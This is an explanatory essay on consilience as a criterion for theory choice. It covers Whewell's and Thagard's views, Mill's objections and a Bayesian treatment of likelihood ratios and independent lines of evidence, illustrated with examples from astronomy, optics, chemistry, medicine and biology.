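# Consilience of evidence as a criterion for theory choice, and its Bayesian interpretation

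## What does consilience mean, and how does Bayesian reasoning weigh evidence?

Consilience is the convergence of independent lines of evidence, or of different classes of facts, on one hypothesis. The English philosopher and historian of science William Whewell introduced the word in 1840. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether such convergence shows that a hypothesis is true or only makes it more credible, and how much more credible if the latter.

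Plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's outer shell consists of slowly moving plates, is a familiar example of consilience. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together. Earthquakes and volcanoes cluster in narrow belts, and deep trenches in the sea floor run along many of the same belts. Ships towing magnetometers recorded stripes of alternating magnetic polarity parallel to the mid-ocean ridges. Mapmakers, seismologists and marine geophysicists collected these facts with different instruments and for different purposes, and all of them are what one would expect if the theory is true. The matching coastlines alone could be chance, but it is much harder to believe that unconnected accidents produced the whole set.

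### Two senses of the word

Writers use "consilience" for two things that often occur together but are not the same.

In current scientific usage, consilience usually means agreement among several lines of evidence that bear on one claim. A line of evidence is a body of results from one method or source. Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, reports that Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, describes scientific consensus in much the same terms, with researchers pursuing a question along "independent lines of inquiry" and their results together pointing to one answer.

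Whewell instead used "consilience" to mean one theory explaining several classes of facts, where a class of facts is a group that investigators treat as one kind of thing to be explained. In *Novum organon renovatum* (1858), he applied the word to hypotheses that explain cases "of a kind different from those which were contemplated in the formation" of the hypothesis. His model example was Newton's theory of gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, Newton found that an attraction weakening with the square of the distance accounts for the paths of the planets round the sun, the paths of Jupiter's moons, and the fall of bodies on earth. People had regarded these as different kinds of event, and Newton attributed them to one cause. *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century* (Coko, 2023) keeps to this meaning, using "consilience" for a hypothesis's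 ability to account for different classes of facts. *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (Fisch, 1985) argued that Whewell's notion differs considerably from what later writers mean by the term.

Independent lines of evidence can agree on a claim that unifies little, and a theory can unify different classes of facts without independent evidence. Suppose three laboratories date a single rock by three unrelated chemical methods and get the same age. The evidence agrees strongly, but the rock's age explains almost nothing beyond the three readings. Conversely, the planets and the moons of Jupiter are different classes of facts, but one astronomer with one telescope could supply the data on both. A fault in the telescope would then affect everything that the theory seemed to unify.

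The two senses of consilience also overlap, as Newton's case shows. Once one theory covers both the moon's orbit and a falling apple, each motion can be used to measure the same quantity. The mailing-list essay *CONSILIENCE* uses the mass of the earth as an example. The moon gives one estimate and the apple another, and their agreement is a test of the theory. Two classes of facts explained by one theory can thus become two lines of evidence for it.

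### Theory choice

Theory choice is the decision about which of several rival theories to accept, or at least to rely on. Theories are rivals when they address the same subject and disagree about it. One ground for choosing is fit with the evidence, and philosophers have proposed others, such as simplicity and breadth of scope. Consilience is relevant to theory choice because its value is comparative. If a theory of fixed continents explained the coastlines, earthquake belts and magnetic stripes as well as a theory of moving continents does, those facts would be no reason to prefer the second theory. Butts (1977) argues in *Consilience of Inductions and the Problem of Conceptual Change in Science* that consilience does not measure a theory's acceptability at all when there are no competing theories to compare.

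Coko finds that most nineteenth-century defences of consilience rest on what he calls the no-coincidence argument, that it would be an improbable coincidence for a false hypothesis to fit such a variety of facts. The argument depends on how probable the facts would be if the hypothesis were false. Probability theory can be used to state how much that probability matters, and what else does.

### Credence, odds and the likelihood ratio

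Bayesian reasoning, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, represents degrees of belief as probabilities. These degrees of belief are called credences. A prior credence is the one a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and a posterior credence is the one that person holds afterwards. Write P(*H*) for the prior credence in a hypothesis *H*, and P(*H* | *E*) for the credence in *H* given evidence *E*. Bayes' theorem connects them:

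P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

The awkward term is P(*E*), the probability of the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true, which is often very hard to estimate. There is a simple way to get rid of it. Write the same equation for not-*H*, the claim that the hypothesis is false, and divide the first equation by the second. P(*E*) cancels, and what remains is the theorem in odds form:

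P(*H* | *E*) / P(not-*H* | *E*) = [P(*H*) / P(not-*H*)] × [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not-*H*)]

The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse at odds of 7 to 5 to win, which has a 7 in 12 chance. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio above 1 raises them, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

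According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence affects the comparison of hypotheses only through likelihood ratios. Everything else that bears on the choice, including judgements about simplicity or about whether a hypothesis offers a credible mechanism, enters through the prior. So if convergence makes a theory more credible, a Bayesian account of consilience has to represent the extra credibility in the likelihood ratio or the prior.

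One can also take the likelihood ratio against a named rival instead of against not-*H*, and the two ratios can differ greatly. Not-*H* covers every way in which *H* could be false, so the probability of the evidence on not-*H* is an average over the rivals, weighted by their shares of the prior. Suppose *H* gives the evidence a probability of 50%. Rival A holds nine-tenths of the remaining prior credence and gives the evidence a probability of 2%, while rival B holds the other tenth and gives it 50%. The likelihood ratio of *H* is 25 against A and 1 against B. On not-*H*, the evidence has an average probability of 6.8%, so the ratio is a little over 7. In real research, not-*H* also includes hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet, and the probability of the evidence on those is almost never calculable. A posterior calculated only from known rivals is therefore an upper limit on the credence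 the hypothesis deserves.

Some statisticians think reports of evidence should leave out the prior. Richard Royall, whose view the encyclopedia's entry on Bayes' theorem describes, held that priors are generally unknown or personal, and that scientists should report only the likelihood ratio between named hypotheses. This objection has force where investigators disagree about the priors but agree about the likelihoods, as they may in a well-designed experiment. But hypotheses that imply a definite probability for the data are fairly rare. Plate tectonics, for example, does not give an exact probability that two coastlines will match. In such cases the likelihoods also depend on judgement, so leaving out the prior does not make the result objective.

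### Support gained and credence reached

"The evidence supports the hypothesis" can mean that the evidence raised the credence in the hypothesis, which is incremental support, or that the hypothesis is now credible. Arguments about consilience often shift from one meaning to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) calls the two meanings relevance and firmness, respectively, and notes that philosophers have repeatedly had to insist on the distinction.

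The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a drug test in a population where 3% of people use heroin. The test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. Joe, chosen at random, tests positive. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.10, or 9.5, and the credence that Joe is a user rises from 3% to 22.7%. The credence has risen more than sevenfold, which is strong incremental support. But Joe is still far more likely not to use heroin, because non-users are so common that their false positives outnumber the true positives. Psychologists call the error of judging by the test result alone the base-rate fallacy.

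The no-coincidence argument is open to the same mistake. The claim that the facts would be a remarkable coincidence if the hypothesis were false concerns the likelihood ratio. To conclude that the hypothesis is probably true, we also need to know how credible it was beforehand.

### Three lines of evidence together

A doctor testing for a disease can use three lines of evidence, each weak on its own: a blood marker, a scan and a measurement of nerve conduction. One patient has the disease for every hundred who do not, so the prior odds are 1 to 100. Each test is positive in half of the patients who have the disease and in a tenth of those who do not, so a positive result on any of them has a likelihood ratio of 5.

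Suppose also that the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result does not change the probability of the other. Here, among people with the disease, those with a positive blood marker are just as likely as the rest to have a positive scan, and the same holds among people without the disease.

In a hypothetical group of 20,200 patients, 200 have the disease and 20,000 do not. The blood marker is positive in 100 of the sick and 2,000 of the healthy. Those 2,100 people then have the scan, which is positive in 50 of the sick and 200 of the healthy. The 250 people with both positive results then have the nerve test, which is positive in 25 of the sick and 20 of the healthy. Of the 45 patients with three positive results, 25 have the disease, or about 56%.

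| Positive results | Odds on the disease | Credence | Weight of evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 100 | 1.0% | 0 |
| One | 5 to 100 | 4.8% | 0.7 |
| Two | 25 to 100 | 20% | 1.4 |
| Three | 125 to 100 | 55.6% | 2.1 |

The odds form gives the same answer, since multiplying odds of 1 to 100 by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 gives odds of 125 to 100. After one positive test, the probability of disease is only about 5%, but after three, the patient is slightly more likely to have the disease than not. Each test comes back negative for half of the sick and nine-tenths of the healthy, so the number of false positives falls much faster than the number of true positives.

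The final credence still depends heavily on the prior. The same three results give identical support in all these cases, but they would take even prior odds to a credence of 99% and prior odds of 1 to 10,000 to barely more than 1%.

The last column of the table shows that support as a weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Weights can be added because multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains. In base 10, a ratio of 5 has a weight of about 0.7. The prior odds of 1 to 100 have a logarithm of −2 and the three tests add 2.1, so the total is just above zero, the logarithm of even odds.

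Weight is a better measure here than the rise in credence. The first positive test raised the credence by less than 4 percentage points and the third by more than 35, although the tests are equally good. To count them equally, a measure must give a conditionally independent result the same value regardless of the results already in. The encyclopedia's entry on confirmation reports a theorem that, given two basic requirements on any measure of support, only measures that rise with the likelihood ratio do this.

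Conditional independence means that the two results are unrelated among the sick and among the healthy, considered separately. They can still be related across all 20,200 patients. The scan would be positive in 10.4% of all patients but is positive in 11.9% of those with a positive blood marker, because that group contains a larger share of sick people. This link is harmless, since it comes from the hypothesis itself.

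Multiplying the tests' separate ratios is correct only with that exclusion. In general, the second test contributes a ratio that already takes the first result into account, P(*E*₂ | *H* and *E*₁) divided by P(*E*₂ | not-*H* and *E*₁). Under conditional independence, *E*₁ drops out of both probabilities, so the second test contributes the same ratio it would have alone, and the three fives multiply to 125.

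## What did Whewell and Thagard mean by consilience?

Whewell based the authority of consilience on his view of how scientists arrive at laws, and his claims for it make little sense without that view. He neither had nor sought a numerical measure of support for a scientific theory, like the likelihood ratio a doctor can give for a blood test.

### Binding facts under a conception

Induction usually means generalising from cases, as when we infer from the elliptical orbits of Mercury, Venus and Mars that all the planets move in ellipses. Whewell thought this description skips the hard part, because somebody first had to think of the ellipse. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had recorded the positions of Mars for years. Johannes Kepler tried to fit various combinations of circles to the planet's motion, rejected each because the fit was too loose, and then tried an ellipse with the sun at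 one focus. Whewell called this step colligation, or binding together, in which a scientist brings to the facts a conception that the facts did not supply. He compared the facts to pearls and the conception to the string that holds them together.

The string that joins the facts need not be a shape. Whewell, in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences*, gives Kepler's third law as another case. The law relates a planet's distance from the sun to its period, the time it takes to go round. Jupiter lies 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth does and takes 11.86 years. The cube of 5.2 is about 140.6 and the square of 11.86 is about 140.7, and the same match holds for the other planets. A table of distances and periods lists only the numbers, so the reader has to supply the idea of cubing one column and squaring the other.

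Whewell held that the mind supplies the materials for such conceptions. According to Laura Snyder's entry on him in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that we organise experience using "Fundamental Ideas" such as space, time, cause and resemblance. An ellipse is a special form of the idea of space, and a force of the idea of cause. Scientists have to understand these ideas clearly before they can use them, and Kepler succeeded partly because he had a very clear notion of an ellipse. He then generalised from the recorded positions of Mars to all its positions, and from Mars to the other planets. Whewell admitted that this step was often trivially simple.

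### The tests a hypothesis has to pass

If the mind supplies the conception, it may supply a wrong one that still fits the facts that suggested it, so Whewell needed ways to test hypotheses. Coko finds four tests in Whewell's work, each more severe than the one before. The mildest is consistency with the facts already observed, which is easy to pass because the scientist chose the hypothesis to fit those facts.

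The next test is whether a theory predicts new facts of the same kind. A law for the orbit of Mars, for example, must also give the planet's position next year. Whewell valued such successes highly, but he knew that some false theories had achieved them. Ancient astronomers who modeled planetary paths with epicycles, or circles riding on circles, predicted eclipses correctly. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance supposedly released by burning things, correctly predicted the results of many chemical combinations.

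Consilience is Whewell's third test, which requires a hypothesis to cover facts of a new kind without adjustment. He spoke of certainty only when a hypothesis passed this test.

The last test, simplification, takes time to apply. On the emission theory of light, which held that light consists of particles, each new phenomenon called for a new property. To explain the colours of thin films, Newton gave the particles alternating "fits", states in which they easily pass through a surface or easily bounce off it. To explain polarization, his followers further supposed that the particles have sides. The wave theory also needed a new assumption for polarization, that the vibrations run across the direction of travel, but this assumption then yielded the law of double refraction, the splitting of a ray by certain crystals, without any others. Whewell considered consilience and simplification "hardly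 different", because a theory that already covers a new class of facts needs no new parts. Snyder's entry calls the last test coherence and treats it as consilience that happens over time.

### Newton's law and the two cryptograms

Whewell's case for Newton starts from Kepler's three laws. In the first, each planet's orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. In the second, a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The third relates the planets' orbital periods to their distances from the sun. According to Whewell, the inverse-square attraction that explains the third law also explained the first two, though nobody had seen a connection between the laws before.

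We can treat the planets' orbits as circles, which they nearly are. A body moving round a circle of radius *r* in a period *T* accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*². By Kepler's third law, *T*² is proportional to *r*³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/*r*², which is the inverse-square law. If we then stop assuming circular orbits and calculate how a planet moves under this force, we get an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This is Kepler's first law, derived from a force inferred from his third.

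Kepler's second law, the law of equal areas, also follows from the theory, but it is weaker evidence than Whewell's wording suggests. Any force directed at the sun produces equal areas, however it weakens with distance, so the law supports the direction of the force but not the inverse square. All three laws also concern the same planets. Whewell's other astronomical case is better. The force that astronomers had inferred from the way the moon and planets disturb one another's motions also accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow swing of the earth's axis that takes about 26,000 years. Whewell wrote that this match gave the theory "a stamp of truth beyond the power of ingenuity to counterfeit".

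Newton's first attempt at such a match failed. The moon is about 60 earth radii from the centre of the earth, so gravity there should be 3,600 times weaker than at the surface. A stone falls 16 feet in its first second. The moon should therefore fall 16 feet away from a straight path in a minute, since 60 times the time gives 3,600 times the distance. (Whewell mistakenly writes "every second" instead of every minute.) Newton first calculated 13 feet, because he had used a wrong figure for the size of the earth, and he set the idea aside. Whewell tells the story to praise Newton's honesty, but it also shows that a true hypothesis can fail the test of consilience because of a wrong number somewhere else.

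The remaining examples come from optics. Newton devised his theory of fits to explain the colours of thin films, but it did not explain the coloured fringes at the edges of shadows. The English physicist Thomas Young began with phenomena like the fringes, which he explained by the principle that waves can reinforce or cancel one another. The same principle explained the colours of thin films better than Newton's fits did. The wavelength Young calculated from the fringes also agreed closely with the one he had calculated from the films.

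As Coko explains, Whewell liked to compare these tests of a theory to breaking a code. Finding a key that makes sense of the visible symbols corresponds to consistency with known facts. Using the key to work out a covered part of the text, and then uncovering it, corresponds to prediction. For consilience, Whewell imagined two cryptographers working on different cryptograms who independently find the same key.

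That last picture does not quite match the derivation from Kepler's laws, in which a hypothesis framed for one set of facts is extended to another. Whewell described consilience both ways. In one sentence a supposition fits a second class of facts after "being adjusted to one class", and in the next, rules from unconnected quarters "leap to the same point". In Snyder's reconstruction, which follows the second pattern, Newton inferred an inverse-square force from the moons of Jupiter and another from the planets, noticed that the two laws were the same, and only then combined them with the fall of bodies on earth into a universal law. Two cryptographers who have never met would still be better evidence, because Newton drew both inferences himself.

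### Why Whewell thought consilience proved a theory true

Whewell gave two arguments. One was that no accident could produce such an extraordinary coincidence. Coko regards this as an appeal to psychological force, since the example compels assent without showing that error is impossible. In terms of likelihood ratios, evidence can raise a credence to 1 only if it has zero probability on every rival hypothesis, including rivals nobody has thought of, and an extraordinary coincidence has a small but nonzero probability.

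Whewell also argued from history that, as far as he knew, no theory with this kind of support had ever turned out false. Coko reports that later scholars, including Larry Laudan and Menachem Fisch, objected that no number of past cases can establish a universal claim. Whewell also drew his few examples almost entirely from two theories, and even if one consilient theory in ten were false, ten such theories would all be true about 35% of the time. One of his two theories, the wave theory of light as the French physicist Augustin Fresnel had developed it, was at most twenty-five years old when Whewell first made the claim in 1840.

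Whewell's own chapter also contains an awkward case. He defends the old doctrine that nature abhors a vacuum because it brought together facts about pumps, siphons, cupping glasses, and bellows that will not open when their holes are stopped. If one principle covers such varied facts, he says, there is a strong presumption that it is "not altogether baseless". Yet he also calls the doctrine false, since the weight of the air causes these effects. He could reply that the facts all belong to one class, despite appearances, so covering them is not consilience. But we know they belong to one class only because we know about air pressure. If we need the correct theory to identify the classes, we can't use consilience to find that theory.

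Coko suspects that Whewell's confidence rested ultimately on his theology. Whewell believed that God made the world according to certain ideas and planted the germs of the same ideas in human minds, so that our ideas "can and must agree with the world". On Coko's reading, this deals with the possibility that another hypothesis fits the facts equally well. Only a limited number of conceptions can develop from these ideas, and a God who means us to know the world would not let a mistaken conception fit widely separated classes of facts.

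Laudan (1981), in *William Whewell on the consilience of inductions*, argues that stressing Whewell's rationalist side hides how empirical his theory of science is, and he counts consilience among its most important empiricist elements. Both readings have some support. Whewell did argue for consilience from cases, and the theology is certainly his, although its use as a premise for consilience is Coko's reconstruction. Even with that premise, certainty does not follow, because Whewell held that the planted ideas begin as germs and become clear only slowly. Astronomers, for example, used the idea of space for centuries to construct epicycles. To be certain, a scientist would have to know that an idea had become clear enough to trust.

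### Mill's inscription with two meanings

Other writers of the period also gave great weight to unexpected support. In 1830, before Whewell had named consilience, the astronomer John Herschel described most major inductions as "conclusions from a few cases, verified by trial on many", in a passage that *Consilience of Inductions and the Problem of Conceptual Change in Science* quotes. Herschel thought the best sign of a sound induction was verification from where nobody expected it, or even from cases that had at first seemed to count against it. He also warned that the surprise often gives such a case "a weight beyond its due philosophical value". The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons argued in 1874 that infinitely many formulae will fit any set of numbers. He doubted that science reaches certainty, but wrote that a law which harmonises many different facts comes close to it.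 Coko points out that Jevons neither argued for this nor defined "different".

The philosopher John Stuart Mill accepted Whewell's comparison with an inscription but used it against him. He argued that an erroneous reading that fits all the visible letters will probably fit the few hidden ones too, and certainly will if the author composed the inscription to have a double sense. Mill thought it made no difference whether a hypothesis explained old facts or new ones, or whether the new ones were of a different kind, because another hypothesis might explain them equally well. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would accept a hypothesis if elimination showed it to be the only one consistent with the facts. He would not accept the wave theory of light even as probable, because its causes were unobservable and it had nothing in its favour except that it fitted the facts.

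Whewell replied by challenging anyone with a fertile imagination to devise one other hypothesis that accounted for the coloured fringes of shadows, or for the irregularities in the moon's motion, as completely as the existing ones did. He said nobody had ever taken up the challenge.

A small calculation shows that Mill was partly right. Suppose hypothesis *H* and its double *D* each have a prior credence of 10%, and both make the evidence certain. Less successful rivals share the other 80% and give the evidence a probability of 1%. After the evidence, *H* has a credence of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.008), or about 48%. The evidence has raised *H* almost fivefold, so Mill was wrong to deny it any probability on such grounds. But *D* is also at 48%, and no amount of further agreement will lift *H* above 50% as long as *D* agrees equally well. Whewell's challenge was therefore the right reply, because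 it concerns whether such a double exists, though a failure to find one shows only that nobody has thought of it.

Mill was also less hostile to consilience than his quarrel with Whewell suggests. According to Coko, Mill allowed that a causal law becomes considerably more certain when it explains a complex effect that nobody had connected with it, provided that experiment or observation had already established the law. He objected to hypotheses that lacked this independent support.

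### Consilient theories that turned out false

Whewell's two best examples of consilience, Newton's theory of gravitation and the wave theory of light, turned out not to be strictly true, so consilience does not guarantee truth. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun advances by 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the discrepancy without a gravitational force. The wave theory of Whewell's day required an ether, a medium filling all space for the waves to travel through. Physicists gave up the ether early in the twentieth century, and they needed quantum theory to explain how light knocks electrons out of metals.

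Snyder (2005), in *Confirmation for a Modest Realism*, concedes that Whewell's claim that consilience guarantees truth is clearly wrong, but argues that consilience is still evidence. In her view, even a false consilient theory captures part of the world's division into natural kinds, groupings that reflect real causes and not merely our convenience. The history of gravity supports her view. Newton put tides, planets and falling stones into one group, and general relativity keeps them there. Whewell himself had said something similar about imperfect hypotheses, that we may find our reason for linking certain facts was false and still be able to "translate it into the language of truth".

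But other theories do well by the same standard. Phlogiston chemists grouped burning with the change of a metal into a powdery calx, and chemists still treat the two as one kind of reaction, oxidation. Yet Whewell himself used phlogiston as an example of a theory that failed when applied to a new class of facts. A grouping that survives is perhaps a sign that people had noticed a real similarity, which may take much less than consilience. And no one in 1840 could have known that the grouping of light phenomena would last and the ether would not.

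Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science who wrote on consilience in 1968 and 1971, asked a different question. Suppose observations of the planets already support Newton's theory, but nobody has yet observed the return of a comet. Hesse wanted to know whether the planetary evidence makes the theory's prediction about the comet more credible. Whewell wrote about how much more credible the theory becomes once the comet has returned on time.

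Evidence can support a theory without supporting everything the theory implies. If we combine Newton's mechanics and the germ theory of disease into one theory, observations of the planets support the first half and so raise our credence in the whole. But they give us no reason to expect that boiling water will prevent cholera. To answer Hesse's question, we need to know how the parts of a theory are connected. This matters less if we only want to know whether a successful test has raised our credence in the theory.

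### Thagard counts the classes

*A melhor explicação* (Thagard, 2017), an authorised Portuguese translation of a 1978 article by the philosopher Paul Thagard, keeps Whewell's classes of facts but drops his claim to certainty. Its subject is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Earlier advocates of such inference had offered little guidance on what makes one explanation better than another. Thagard looked at how scientists had argued for their theories and found three criteria: consilience, simplicity and analogy. These are standards to weigh against each other, so a theory can fall short on one and still be the best. Meeting all three does not prove the theory true.

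A theory is consilient, by his definition, if it explains at least two classes of facts. It does so with the help of auxiliary hypotheses, extra assumptions that serve a narrow range of facts, and of conditions that scientists already accept. To compare two theories he offers a choice of definitions. The first theory is more consilient than the second if:

1. it explains a larger number of classes; or
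2. it explains every class that the second explains, and at least one more.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose one theory explains classes *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, and its rival explains *a*, *b* and *f*. By the first definition the first theory is more consilient, because it explains five classes and its rival only three, but by the second neither is, because each explains something the other doesn't. Here Thagard would favour the theory that explains the more important facts, or turn to the other criteria.

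The choice matters more than he allows. If we split *f* into four narrower classes, the rival leads by six to five, although neither theory has explained anything new. The second definition avoids this problem if each theory explains a class wholly or not at all, because a finer division then cannot change whether one theory covers everything the other covers. But the second definition leaves many pairs of theories unranked, and real scientific disputes often involve such pairs.

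One of Thagard's cases, from chemistry, illustrates both definitions. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier held that burning bodies combine with oxygen. His theory could explain combustion, the change of metals into calx, and the weight that bodies gain as they burn. Phlogiston chemists had mostly ignored the gain in weight, and those who addressed it had to suppose that phlogiston has negative weight. Lavoisier's theory is therefore more consilient if we count classes of facts. But phlogiston chemists could also explain why the metals resemble one another, since on their theory all metals contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's theory could not explain this, so it was not more consilient than its rival on the second definition. Thagard accepts that one theory can replace another as the best explanation without explaining everything that the old one did.

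So far the measure is static, because it counts the classes of facts a theory explains at one moment. Thagard notes that Whewell's notion was about change over time, so he also defines a dynamic version. A theory is dynamically consilient if it now explains more classes than it did when its author first proposed it. For example, the astronomer Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, and this counts because nobody had previously applied the theory to comets. Another correct prediction of Mars's position would add little, because the theory already explained the motions of planets.

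The wave theory of light is his fullest example. In 1690 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens used it to explain why light travels in straight lines, reflects and refracts, along with some facts about double refraction. Between 1802 and 1804 Young extended it to facts about colour, and from 1815 Fresnel extended it to polarization and diffraction, the bending of light round edges. Fresnel complained that Newton's theory needed a separate hypothesis for each of these phenomena, whereas his own unified them.

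However, Fresnel could explain polarization only by changing the theory. Earlier wave theorists had thought that light vibrates along its direction of travel, as sound does, but he proposed that it vibrates across that direction. Thagard calls growth through such changes radical, and growth without them conservative. Because a theorist can always add an assumption just to explain a troublesome fact, Thagard requires the altered theory to explain something further without another alteration. The wave theory met this requirement if Whewell's history is right that the crosswise vibrations Fresnel had adopted for polarization later gave the law of double refraction.

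Charles Darwin used the criterion in almost its modern form. In the sixth edition of *On the Origin of Species* he wrote that a false theory would hardly explain so satisfactorily the "several large classes of facts" he had described. These included the geographical distribution of species, the useless remnants of organs in many animals, and the way species fall into groups within groups. Critics had called this an unsafe way to argue. Darwin answered that people judge the common events of life this way and that the greatest natural philosophers had relied on the same method. His conclusion is more modest than Whewell's because he claims only that a false theory would be unlikely to do so well.

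Darwin overreaches when he credits all this to natural selection. Every class of facts favors his theory over the separate creation of each species, which was the rival he had in mind. But we should also expect useless remnants and groups within groups if species descended from common ancestors by some other process. The likelihood ratio of these two classes between natural selection and such a process is therefore close to 1. They are strong evidence for common descent but weak evidence for natural selection.

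### What makes a class

Thagard admits that the notion of a class of facts is the hardest part of his definition. He treats the division into classes as a practical matter that depends on how scientists at a given time organise what they know, not on divisions already in the world. Rival theorists usually share these classes because they work in the same period. Newton and Huygens, for example, both treated reflection and refraction as different things to explain. Facts about the finches and the tortoises of the Galápagos likewise form one class, because both concern how animals are distributed over the same islands.

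Thagard borrows an example from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. We infer that a stranger is a Catholic priest because this would explain why he knows Latin, wears a black suit with a white collar, and has never married. Adding that the left and right legs of his trousers are both black does not strengthen the inference. The variety of the facts matters, not their number. Thagard does not expect anyone to find a formal definition of variety.

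On Snyder's reading, Whewell wanted the classes to have a basis in nature rather than be a merely practical division. Events belong to one class when they share a cause, and consilience shows that two apparent classes are parts of a larger one. But if we count classes this way, a theory looks less consilient the more completely it unifies its subject. Once Newton has succeeded, the fall of a stone and the orbit of the moon are one kind of event, so a student who counts classes using Newton's theory will find fewer than Newton did. Whewell had noticed the psychological side of this when he wrote that once someone has strung the pearls, they "seem to form a chain by their nature". The count therefore has to use the classes that people recognised before the theory arrived, as Thagard's appeal to historical context allows.

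Even with the classes fixed, counting them gives two kinds of theory too much credit. The first is a theory flexible enough to accommodate anything. Lavoisier made this criticism of the phlogiston theory, and critics have said the same of psychoanalysis. Thagard considers requiring a consilient theory to name some facts that it could not explain, but rejects this as too easy to satisfy. Psychoanalysis, for example, does not explain the price of gold. He relies mainly on simplicity instead, penalising theories for auxiliary hypotheses with narrow uses.

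The combination of Newton's mechanics with the germ theory is harder to rule out. It explains more classes of facts than either theory does alone, on both of Thagard's comparative definitions, and it needs no new auxiliary hypotheses. Yet it can be no more probable than the less probable of the two theories. Whewell's version of consilience excludes it because whoever joined the theories had both sets of facts in view from the start. Thagard's dynamic version also excludes it until one of the two theories explains something new.

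Thagard's remark about the Galápagos goes further than his definition. He says that if Darwin had had some reason to expect the finches to be distributed quite differently from the tortoises, the two might have counted as separate classes after all. Whether facts belong to separate classes would then depend on what one of them leads an investigator to expect about the other.

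## When are lines of evidence independent?

Thagard was inclined to count facts about finches and tortoises as one class if the facts about the finches lead a naturalist to expect the same of the tortoises. A similar test for independence, requiring that lines of evidence tell us nothing about one another, would exclude nearly all good evidence. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, cite an example from Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, in which a newspaper and a radio station report the same baseball game. Even if the reporters have never met, anyone who reads that the home team won will expect to hear it on the radio too, because both reports depend on the score.

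### Independence once the hypothesis is fixed

The doctor's blood marker and scan were linked in the same way, and more accurate tests are linked more strongly. Suppose each of two tests is positive 90% of the time when a hypothesis is true and 10% of the time when it is false, and the prior credence in the hypothesis is 50%. A positive result on the first test then raises the chance of a positive result on the second from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

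Schlosshauer and Wheeler give the general rule that the correlation between two conditionally independent lines of evidence is the product of each line's correlation with the hypothesis. Here each test has a correlation of 0.8 with the hypothesis, so the tests have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Two conditionally independent lines can be uncorrelated only if at least one of them is uncorrelated with the hypothesis and is therefore not evidence for it. A correlation well above 0.64 would mean that something besides the hypothesis connects the tests, such as a contaminated chemical used in both.

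So the definition has to hold the hypothesis fixed. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument Stegenga and Menon adopt, assumes that the hypothesis accounts for the whole connection between two results. Hans Reichenbach, in his work on common causes, called this relation screening off. Under this assumption, the likelihood ratios multiply, as they did for the doctor's three tests. If both ratios are above 1, their product is larger than either, so a second favourable line always adds support.

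Fitelson defines two lines of evidence as independent regarding a hypothesis if each gives it the same incremental support whether or not the other is already known. This is slightly less demanding than conditional independence, because one result can change the probability of the other as long as the other's likelihood ratio stays the same. Suppose a positive result on one test doubles the chance of a positive result on another, from 40% to 80% if the hypothesis is true and from 10% to 20% if it is false. The results are not conditionally independent, but the second test has a likelihood ratio of 4 with or without the first result, so its weight of evidence is unchanged.

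Conditional independence has to hold if the hypothesis is false as well as if it is true, and the false case causes more trouble. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach, whose objection Stegenga and Menon discuss, points out that a hypothesis can be false in many ways. One result may favour a particular rival, and that rival may then make the next result more likely. In the earlier example of rivals A and B, only B fitted the evidence as well as the hypothesis did, and the likelihood ratio was a little over 7. If a second result has the same probabilities and is independent of the first on each of the three hypotheses, multiplying the ratios gives 54, but the correct figure is just under 10. This is because the first result has raised B's share of the credence in not-*H* from 10% to about 74%, and B makes the second result as probable as the hypothesis does.

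### Different materials, dependent results

When scientists call two lines of evidence independent, they usually mean that they rest on different materials, assumptions or theories. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence. The philosopher Ian Hacking appealed to it when he wrote that we can trust a structure seen through different kinds of microscope because the instruments work by "essentially unrelated chunks of physics".

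The mesosome shows what can happen when lines of evidence are not independent. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria. They saw it with light and electron microscopes, after preserving the cells by several methods, and one researcher claimed to have seen it in living bacteria. Biochemists purified it and tried to work out what it did. Most biologists later concluded that sample preparation had created it. According to Stegenga and Menon, the lines of evidence relied on a shared preparation technique, so the same error could affect all of them.

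A hypothesis can be true even when the lines of evidence for it are dependent. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty argued that DNA is the substance that can turn a harmless strain of bacteria into a deadly one. They had six kinds of evidence, including the substance's chemical composition, its absorption of ultraviolet light, and its loss of activity when treated with an enzyme that breaks down DNA. Critics replied that all six came from analyses of the same extract, which might contain up to 5% protein that the tests of the day could not detect, and that this protein could be the active ingredient. The critics were right that the six kinds of evidence shared this weakness, but Avery's conclusion was correct.

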